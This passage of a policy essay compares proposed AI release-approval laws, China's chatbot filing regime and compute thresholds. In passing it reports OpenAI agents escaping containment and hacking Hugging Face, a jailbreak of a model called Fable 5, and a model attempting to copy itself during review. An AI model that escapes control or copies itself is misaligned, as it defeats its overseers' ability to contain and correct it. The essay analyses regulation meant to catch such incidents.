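- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care, legally requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could also block certain releases and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text by September 14, and they still disagreed about how much power to give the government and who should run the tests.

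The AI Kill Switch Act deals more with emergencies than with releases. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Lieu introduced it in July with Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, days after an OpenAI model had escaped its testing environment and hacked another AI company. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 to require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut systems down. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The death and damage thresholds are clear, but officials who had to rely on them could act only after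 the harm had occurred.

Senator Cantwell's October framework has no legislative text. Under it, NIST would write safety standards, models that show dangerous capabilities would face stricter oversight, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously. An aide told Roll Call that enforcement would be settled later and that the framework might become several bills (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Cantwell was not part of Thune's negotiations.

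| Decision | Anthropic's plan | Senate talks (September) | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Over 10^25 operations, from developers with large AI revenue or spending | The most advanced; no definition yet | Over 10^26 operations | A federal cybersecurity agency decides by rule | Frontier models, including open ones |
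| What reviewers test | Four named risks | Not settled | Whatever a licensed verifier's plan contains | No release test reported | Catastrophic risks, under NIST standards |
| What counts as passing | None of the four violations | "Unsafe", not yet defined | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | No pass mark; an incident triggers action | Standards that NIST has yet to write |
| How long it takes | Temporary remedies could end unless a court upholds them | Not settled | No wait before release; orders last 45 days, then 90 | Not reported | Testing never stops |
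| What remedy follows | Fines, a ban on further releases, limits on use | A blocked release | Suspension or restriction; up to $10 million a day for defying it | Slowdown, then shutdown; up to $20 million a day for defying it | Not settled; perhaps civil or criminal penalties |
| Who can depart from the criteria | Not the agency, under the "cabined" option | Not settled | The commerce secretary can suspend a model that has passed | The homeland security secretary chooses the response | Not settled |

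Anthropic's plan and the FRONTIER Act use numbers to define what they cover, but none of the five proposals sets a numerical pass mark. They differ mainly in whose judgement they rely on instead. Cantwell would rely on NIST, and the FRONTIER Act on licensed verifiers, with the commerce secretary able to step in if needed. Under Anthropic's "cabined" option, the agency could not block a model if a private evaluator had done its work properly and found no serious danger, even if the agency's own experts were alarmed. This would tightly limit the agency's discretion and make the choice of evaluator critical. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may look for a lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best of them at random.

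### When an exception swallows the rule

Critics of such compromises can object that people will use the exceptions so often that the written limits hardly matter, as happened in American medical-device law. In 1976 Congress required makers of the riskiest new devices to prove them safe and effective before sale, but exempted any device that was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A House subcommittee found in 1983 that nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 new devices in the riskiest class had entered the market through the exemption, and the Supreme Court repeated the finding in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996).

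A severity scale that compares each model with its competitors could also let the accepted level of danger rise gradually. Each new model might be only slightly more dangerous than those already public, and would then become part of the baseline for the next. A legislature could prevent this by fixing the baseline, for example at what an attacker could do without AI.

Exceptions can also expand the power to block. The FRONTIER Act's July text lets the secretary renew a final order any number of times, with a new finding every 90 days. One provisional order, one final order and three renewals could keep a model off the market for 405 days, by which time it would probably be obsolete. The secretary needs new facts to issue a second provisional order, but can renew a final order on the same facts by finding that the danger persists.

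To stop officials from avoiding these limits, the text makes the emergency procedure the only way for anyone in the government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. This rule might not have covered the June letter, because Lutnick cited military-intelligence uses and later "diversion risks". An official who prefers export controls could avoid the rule by giving a different reason.

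Another safeguard may even discourage the secretary from publishing methods for assessing the danger. If the secretary has published such methods, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them. But the text doesn't require publication, so a secretary who publishes nothing has more freedom. Congress could remove that incentive by setting a deadline for publication and barring final orders until the methods are public. The secretary could still issue provisional orders in an emergency.

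Anthropic's closed list of violations also has a gap. An agency that dislikes a favourable evaluation could find that the evaluator was not "sufficiently" qualified or had too little time, and so block a model over a risk the agency is not allowed to assess directly. Licensing evaluators beforehand would make this harder, because the agency would have to approve or reject them before knowing their conclusions. Requiring the agency to sue for its remedies, as Anthropic also suggests, would at least make it defend the finding before a judge.

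## The case against any approval power, and the example of China

Gaps like this one lead some critics to reject approval powers altogether. They think it matters little whether a legislature writes rules or standards, because officials who can withhold approval will gradually free themselves from either. They expect officials to add an unpublished test to the published one, then delay approval without explanation, then impose conditions unrelated to safety. If these critics are right, the only real choice is whether to create the power at all.

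### How a narrow power could grow

Loesel (2026) argues against any approval power in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. Developers would need government approval before they could earn revenue from a finished model, so officials could extract concessions. One administration might ask for proof that a model won't help users build a cyber weapon, and a later one might ask the developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X".

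Officials could pressure developers into accepting demands by delaying approval, without refusing anything. Suppose a model would earn a hypothetical $520 million in the six months before a rival overtakes it. Each week of delay costs the developer $20 million, so it gains by accepting any demand that costs less than that and saves a week. Automatic approval if officials miss a deadline would remove much of this leverage, provided they couldn't restart the review period by asking for more information.

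Castro makes a similar argument in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published in May by the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank. Castro writes that once a release needs permission, technical decisions "inevitably become political ones", and gives Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as an example. In February, as the R Street Institute recounts, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. With an approval power, the government could have held up all of Anthropic's sales, including those to private customers.

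Castro also compares AI models to books. American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission, and even the narrow review of books written by former national security officials has caused years of disputes. The comparison is a good argument against reviewing a model's political opinions, but a weaker one against testing whether a model can hack into a power station, because a book cannot do that by itself.

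R Street, which also favours light regulation, calls the June 12 letter the preclearance that Order 14409 had disclaimed. It warns that export controls are now a "standing policy tool" that can be used against any AI company that becomes inconvenient. The letter is the best American evidence of drift, but it also complicates the case against approval. Lutnick relied on export-control law that predated the order, so refusing to create a new power would not have stopped him.

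### Queues and competition with China

Sacks, whose phone call reportedly derailed the May order, made a more practical objection in August. He predicted that a regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The DMV is the office where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks added that this would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Castro argues that attackers could download open-weight models from abroad while American developers waited for approval.

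Queues depend partly on staffing. With 24 releases a year and 30 days for each review, the government would need two teams working constantly, and probably three or four because releases tend to bunch. The government could afford that, though it would be hard on CAISI's present budget.

Kahn replies that regulated industries often thrive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and the United States won the Cold War while strictly controlling nuclear material. But these examples mostly concern regulation in general. American carmakers certify for themselves that new cars meet federal crash standards, so they don't wait for the kind of approval Sacks opposes. Drugs and airliners are closer comparisons because both need government approval before sale, and both industries have grown very large. But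 a successful drug or airliner sells for many years, while a rival may overtake a frontier model in months, so the same wait uses up much more of the model's commercial life.

### How registration became approval in China

Loesel's main evidence of drift is China's registration system. In March 2022, China began to regulate recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see. Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people had to file basic information and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service, but they didn't have to wait for permission.

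The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, changed little about this on paper. Article 17 requires a security assessment and the same algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The translation is from Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The measures also require chatbots' output to represent "core socialist values".

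Practice changed much more. Officials began withholding acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied with the model's safety and security, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024). Bit Wise describes a second, much harder filing for public-facing services, which regulators had not set out in any formal procedure. The company gives officials test accounts to try the model, and it may have to retrain the model several times before they are satisfied. One lawyer explained that "practice started first" and that formal law-making might follow.

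Scholars have disagreed about whether to call this process registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported that many companies registered their assessments with local offices and needed no licence. That may well describe the easier filing. For public chatbots, Sheehan's comparison with licensing seems more accurate, because officials test the model before release and can keep it offline. Officials gained this power under a duty to register, without any clear change in the legal text.

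### The numbers in the national standard

Officials later wrote down more of what they wanted. A standards body released draft tests in October 2023, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. The current figures are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
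|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, size not stated | At most 5 per cent illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 per cent of each type | At least 98 per cent acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 per cent safe |
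| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5 per cent |

The last requirement stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse anything political, since the bank must include questions about China's political system, history and beliefs. The bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, but a model is tested on only a sample of them, so press accounts are wrong when they describe the standard as a 2,000-question exam. A model can answer a tenth of the sampled questions unsafely and still pass.

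Only two of the pass marks in the table, the 5 per cent limit on data sources and the 90 per cent mark for safe answers, appear in the standard's main text. The others are in an appendix "for reference", and the letters GB/T mean that the standard is a recommended one. CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry. But the standard is meant to support filing, so a company that wants officials to accept its filing has good reason to meet every pass mark.

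The percentages also depend on vague words, so although the pass mark is transparent in Diver's sense, the definition of a safe answer is not. An answer counts as safe if it avoids 31 listed risks, which include harming "the national image" and undermining "social stability". Two assessors who disagreed about 60 answers out of 1,000 could score the same model at 93 and 87 per cent, and only one of them would pass it.

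### What officials ask for in practice

In 2024 companies faced demands well above these minimums. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions from each company. It also wanted 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The test bank was 10 to 35 times the minimum in today's standard. Officials' demands may have moved closer to the standard since it took effect.

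An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the firm failed its first review for reasons that weren't very clear. It passed the second time, after a months-long process, according to a summary in Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*. Bit Wise found no official account of what the inspectors test. The government publishes successful filings but not failures, and a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again, sometimes for a long time.

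The written test has given rise to agencies that coach chatbots to pass it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. Chinese developers thus build their models to pass this test, but they also have to meet demands that are not published.

Apple's wait to launch Apple Intelligence in China is the clearest known example of a withheld approval. In 2024, a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process", but that device makers using approved Chinese models would find it "simple and straightforward", according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). Apple then chose Alibaba as its partner, but the application still stalled. In June 2025, MacRumors' *iOS 18.6 Apple Intelligence Launch in China Delayed* (2025) reported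 that the Financial Times attributed the delay to political tension with the United States. The national standard has no criterion for diplomatic relations. Tolomia's *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (2026) reports that the regulator cleared the service on July 15, 2026. That was more than 13 months after news of the delay broke.

Most approvals attract no such attention, and their number has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* counts 302 services filed by the end of 2024, 238 of them new that year. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports a total of 1,245 as of October 31, 2026. Officials accepted 133 of those in September and October, about 66 a month, compared with about 20 a month in 2024.

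Local offices also run a lighter process for apps that only call a model already on file. These need only register before going online, according to 网信北京's *北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）* (2026), a notice from Beijing's regulator. Nationally, 955 had registered by the end of October. The totals include many minor services and omit everyone still waiting, so they can't confirm or refute Sacks's point about queues. But they show that officials with an approval power sometimes choose to use it less.

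### How far the Chinese example carries

Chinese officials turned a filing requirement into a power to block, as Loesel says, and written pass marks don't seem to have removed their discretion. But Loesel warns of a safety review that gradually becomes a way to control opinion, and in China controlling opinion was the purpose from the start. Sheehan traces the first algorithm rules to the Communist Party's concern about what news apps were promoting. Officials also began with informal bargaining over vague values and added numerical criteria only later. China's example therefore doesn't show whether a narrow power with fixed criteria would stay that way.

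China also lacks the institutions most likely to prevent drift, so its example provides no evidence of how well they would work. Sheehan writes that the regulations give citizens meaningful protection from companies but not from the party-state. A Chinese developer has no independent court in which to challenge the regulator, and the regulator doesn't publish reasons for its refusals. An American agency that refused a model under an ordinary licensing statute would normally have to explain its decision, and the developer could ask a judge to review the explanation.

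China's example can show that a numerical pass mark does little to limit officials who can demand extra tests, delay their decision and keep their reasons private. This is relevant to the United States, where officials have never published their reasons for clearing GPT-5.6.

As for Sacks's other claim, Chinese developers do face constraints on release, and the government proposed more in October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them there through an online interface. Open-source releases would get automatic licences, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), so Castro's attackers could probably still download those models.

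Sacks has a stronger case if he means the tests that American reviewers care about, because the Chinese standard does not list hacking or biological weapons among its 31 risks. That could change. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Two of the three work at Chinese institutions, but their report is not government policy.

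### Control without a formal process

Loesel and Castro would rather rely on voluntary testing by CAISI. Frazier and Rozenshtein replied to opponents of the May order that without even a voluntary process, officials would still get access to models through back channels, on terms set case by case. The former White House AI adviser Dean Ball has called such an arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". Frazier and Rozenshtein also argued that after a serious AI cyberattack, a government with no orderly process would probably overreach.

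The June 12 letter came 17 days after their article and looks much like what they feared. But Trump had signed the order by then, and officials bypassed it. A statute could block such workarounds, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act is meant to do for imminent catastrophic risks.

Voluntary arrangements can also turn into government approval. OpenAI agreed to a request it was legally free to refuse, and by Altman's account officials ended up approving its customers one by one. Castro acknowledges a related risk, that an administration might use its contracts with AI companies to influence their releases. To prevent this, opponents of approval would need Congress to limit contract conditions, export controls and informal requests, and that law might be as hard to write as a licensing statute.

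## Whether dangerous capabilities can be specified in advance

The case for discretion depends heavily on the claim that a legislature cannot write criteria that identify dangerous models before anyone has built them. Drafters must name the danger, choose what to measure and set a threshold, and they may do one of these well and another badly. For example, legislators have readily named biological weapons as a danger, but there is still no agreed way to measure how much a model helps someone make one.

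The measurement with the longest record is the number of operations used to train a model, which does not itself describe any danger. Rule drafters like it because developers know approximately what the number will be before training begins, and larger training runs have usually produced more capable models.

### Compute thresholds since 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10^23, so the order's drafters evidently thought different dangers needed different thresholds. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS traces the high thresholds in later American bills to it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also uses 10^26, while the EU AI Act uses 10^25.

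When California passed SB 53 in 2025, its computing threshold seemed likely to cover too many companies. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicted that cheaper computing and continued investment could push more models over the threshold.

Something close to the opposite happened at Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. A LessWrong post, backslashN's Shortform (2026), quotes his remark that many "used considerably less" and adds that the figure includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. California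 counts those stages too. In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, saying Anthropic had told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model, though future models would be much bigger.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, points out that Fable and Mythos may well have used more than 10^26 operations, in which case California's threshold would still cover Anthropic's strongest models. But he also guesses that techniques developed in 2026 cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third. If he is right and Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer with those techniques could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26, right at the threshold.

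The arithmetic is unkind to any fixed number. If the computation needed for some dangerous ability falls by a factor *g* each year, a threshold *T* that just catches it today has to fall to

*T* / *g*^*t*

after *t* years. With *g* at 3, a line of 10^26 has to drop to about 1.1 × 10^25 within two years. Yet a line meant to single out the few biggest developers has to rise as everyone spends more. Drafters have often wanted one number to do both jobs. The July text of the FRONTIER Act let an official raise its 10^26 threshold but never lower it, which suits the second job and defeats the first.

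David Sacks objects that the lower threshold, 10^25 operations, would cover too many companies. In October he wrote that an Anthropic-drafted bill using it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he returned to the burden on smaller developers, saying that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan wrote four days later that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, and that most of the year's Claude models would fall below a 10^27 threshold by a factor of more than ten. Sacks may still be right about start-ups, because a compute threshold can catch a small company's harmless model. It can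 also miss a large company's dangerous one. Adding a test based on revenue or spending, as Anthropic's June framework did, fixes only the first problem.

### What a model below the line escapes

Take a hypothetical model that matches the best on the market but took 5 × 10^25 operations to train.

| Law | Threshold | What the developer owes for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Nothing, unless the model was trained mainly on biological data |
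| SB 53 | 10^26 | No transparency report on release, no incident reports about it, no summary of the risks from using it internally |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the European Commission, safety testing, measures against systemic risks, reports of serious incidents, cybersecurity |

In California, a developer's obligations depend on what else it has trained. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", and a company becomes one by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The National Law Review adds that a developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a frontier model. So if Mythos 5 crossed the threshold, Anthropic must still publish the framework, and only its smaller models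 are exempt from the reports. A rival with equally capable models that had never crossed the threshold would not have to publish the framework or the reports.

The practical loss so far is probably small, because Anthropic publishes safety documents for its main models anyway and SB 53 doesn't prescribe how safe a model must be. But a company can end voluntary publication at any time, whereas California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of a legal duty. The gap would matter far more if releases needed government approval, because an agency using the same threshold would never review the model.

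The California legislature partly anticipated this. It warned in the statute's opening findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. The findings did not mention frontier models from one of the largest developers.

They also created a slow process for updating the definitions. By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. It must prefer tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that it does badly on the third. A capability test has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since nobody can run one on a model that doesn't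 exist yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that a recommendation takes effect only if the legislature adopts it.

### How the EU adds judgement to its number

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The basic standard is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, training with more than 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model meets this standard.

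A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. The developer can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of a specific characteristic. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

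- the number of parameters, the training data and the computation used
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- how many businesses and other users it has

The Act gives a figure only for business use, presuming that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

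This handles both errors in the American debate. A developer whose model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train but only forecasts the weather could argue that it isn't a general-purpose model, or try to rebut the presumption. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations that excels at hacking would fall outside SB 53, but the Commission could designate it. Officials can settle most cases quickly by applying the threshold and use their judgement on the unusual ones. The Commission can also amend the threshold without new legislation.

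Diver would object that the annex doesn't weight its criteria. But the stakes are lower than in a decision on release, because designation requires the developer to test and report and doesn't by itself keep the model off the market. I would worry more about regulators not knowing of a dangerous model than about them abusing their discretion. The Act gives some reason for that worry, since only developers above the threshold have to notify anyone.

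 The Commission would have to learn about a capable smaller model from benchmarks, its scientific panel or the press.

### Measurements closer to the danger

Developers have proposed measures that track ability better than compute does. Kaplan was replying to one such proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Each laboratory would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs, so it would have captured the progress that the 10^26 compute threshold missed. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with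 the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to hack.

Regulators could instead test directly for dangerous capabilities, which developers already name in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. It also describes a test for this capability that compares novices' success in a simulation with and without the model. This is good evidence that drafters can specify some dangers in words, although it is harder to turn those words into a lasting pass mark.

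Dangerous capabilities are hard to specify in advance partly because models outgrow tests. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93, and companies have stopped reporting the results. If a legislature had treated MMLU as a danger test in 2020 and set a limit of 60 per cent, GPT-3 would have passed. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 would have failed, along with many models that turned out to be fairly harmless. Officials would have had to block them all, waive the limit or write a new test.

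Harder tests postpone the problem only briefly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) measures how long a task would take a skilled person if a model has a 50% chance of completing it. This length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and the best public models have reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, it would roughly triple during the 180-day wait that the FRONTIER Act's July text would have required for a new threshold. In a year it would reach about 270 hours, and a person attempting one such task for comparison would need almost seven working weeks.

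Tasks with checkable results are easier to score than those without. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. This result is informative about the models, but it consists of experts' opinions. If a legislature set a numerical limit on such a test, it would still be relying on the marker's judgement.

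### What a test of the model alone misses

A reviewer tests one version of a model under particular conditions, while users may give it better tools and much more time. Let *p* be the chance that a model writes a working attack in a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.5 per cent. A reviewer who allows ten attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing a success, while an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99 per cent chance of getting one. This difference matters most for hacking, because a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked, whereas someone trying to make a pathogen can't easily try a thousand sets of instructions.

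Tools can raise *p* as well. A model that fails to find a flaw by reading code may succeed once a user connects it to a program that runs the code and reports each crash. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, perhaps on the material its developer removed. Under SB 53, a developer's total includes the computation for its own later modifications, but not for modifications by others.

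A written protocol can deal with part of this problem by fixing the number of attempts and the tools, and by requiring reviewers to retrain an open-weight model before testing it. It can't cover tools that nobody has invented yet. An official deciding before release can't assess those tools either, but could leave a margin for them. Testing again after release is a better remedy for later changes, whether the law leaves the first decision to a rule or to an official's discretion.

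### The June jailbreak as evidence

Both sides of the debate can cite Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic claims that eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

Advocates of written criteria infer that officials mistook an ordinary ability for a new one because they had no baseline. If the law had allowed a suspension only when a model gave more help than other public models, someone would have had to compare them first, and Fable 5 would probably have stayed online. Opponents of any approval power conclude more broadly that officials will act on weak evidence if the law lets them.

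An advocate of discretion can reply that Anthropic's comparison has the same fault as a saturated exam, because a task that Haiku 4.5 can complete can't show how much more dangerous Fable 5 is. The worry is that a jailbreak may also unlock capabilities that only Fable 5 has. On this view, a rule that compared the models on that one task would have cleared Fable 5 for a bad reason.

The reply is logically sound, but it describes only a possibility, and officials have published no evidence that the jailbreak worked on harder tasks. To find out, testers would need to try it on tasks that Fable 5 can complete without its safeguards and weaker models can't. If the jailbreak fails on those tasks, Anthropic was right that the technique was narrow. If it succeeds, the government had a good reason to act, even though it relied on a poor example. A legislature could write this comparison into a rule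 without knowing which tasks future models will be able to do.

### Whether an agency would have known better

An agency with discretion needs the same measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard they can be to interpret, even with a high level of access to a company. METR was studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. A government reviewer with the same access would have faced the same uncertainty while working to a deadline.

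Officials needed information that Anthropic already had, and the compute record does not show that they needed discretion as well. A rule requiring disclosure of the training computation of every widely used model would have exposed the problem with 10^26 long before December.

Discretion has two advantages here. An official can drop a saturated test at once, while a statutory test stays in force until someone amends it. An official can also respond to behaviour nobody thought to measure, such as a model's attempt to copy itself during a review. These are reasons to let an agency choose and replace its tests, but much weaker reasons to leave the list of dangers open, unless dangers nobody has named turn up fairly often.

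### Surprises foreseen and missed

The recent American surprises mostly involved dangers that someone had already named.

| Surprise | Had drafters named the danger? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Claude models under 10^26 | Yes, catastrophic risk in general | Compute stopped tracking capability |
| OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face | Yes, loss of control | The incident fell below the reporting threshold |
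| The jailbreak of Fable 5 | Yes, cyberattacks | Nobody had agreed on a baseline |

In the clearest case, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, and California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute lists loss of control of a frontier model, but only where it causes death or bodily injury. Its drafters foresaw the danger but set the threshold too high for the state to learn from an early, harmless-looking example.

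Three cases that made the news are a small and skewed sample, and thalidomide remains a good example of a harm that no list contained. For a proper record, reviewers would write down the results of the listed tests before each release and, separately, any other concern that would have led them to refuse the model. A year later, an independent evaluator would compare both with what had happened.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the listed tests miss four dangerous models in 100 reviews. Reviewers using their own judgement would have stopped two of the four, but would also have held back ten harmless models. Discretion is worth having if the benefit of preventing one dangerous release outweighs the harm of five mistaken refusals. If the reviewers would have stopped none of the four, discretion would only add mistaken refusals.

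An approval power would undermine this experiment because nobody would learn what a refused model would have done if released. Voluntary testing suits the experiment better because the developer can release the model even if reviewers object. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, similarly describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about risks for later policy. Voluntary evaluations by CAISI could have started such a record, but officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports.

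## Which approach is more predictable for developers

A developer planning a launch has to forecast the reviewers' decision, however accurately that decision reflects the danger. It would like to know the criterion, so that its staff can tell in advance whether a model will pass, and the date by which the agency will answer. It would also like to know that the agency will give the same answer to a rival with a similar model.

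A government can publish its criteria, set a deadline or treat similar cases consistently without doing the others. China's national standard has a published pass mark, but Apple waited more than a year for an answer. Executive Order 14409 limits the government's early access to 30 days but contains no criterion for release. Bailey's complaint about June was largely about inconsistency, since officials restricted Fable 5 but not weaker models with the same flaw.

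Advocates of rules tend to assume that precise wording produces consistent decisions. A study of nursing homes suggests that it may not.

### Thirty-one standards and a thousand rules

In 1987 Australia began inspecting nursing homes against 31 broad standards, such as whether staff respected residents' dignity and whether the home offered a "homelike environment". Most American inspectors were checking homes against more than a thousand detailed regulations. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared how consistently inspectors in the two countries reached their findings. They had expected inspectors to apply the Australian standards inconsistently, and admit they were embarrassed to describe the standards to American regulators.

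The Australian half of the study covered 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. A government team of two or three inspectors visited each home, and an experienced nurse working for the study inspected it at the same time without discussing the standards with them. The team and the nurse each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". They then compared ratings, argued about the differences and rated again.

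The reliability coefficient for a home's total score, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.93 before the two sides conferred and 0.96 afterwards. Even when rating the homelike environment, they independently gave the same rating in 88 per cent of homes. The American figures, from earlier studies, were much lower.

| American study | Who inspected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | A state team, then a federal team about a month later | Both teams cited only 8 per cent of the 437 deficiencies |
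| Tennessee, 21 homes | Two state teams, a day apart | The second team cited 25 per cent of the regulations that the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | Two teams at the same time | Both teams cited 58 per cent of the deficiencies |

Homes could have corrected faults between visits in Wisconsin and Tennessee, but there the second team found more faults than the first.

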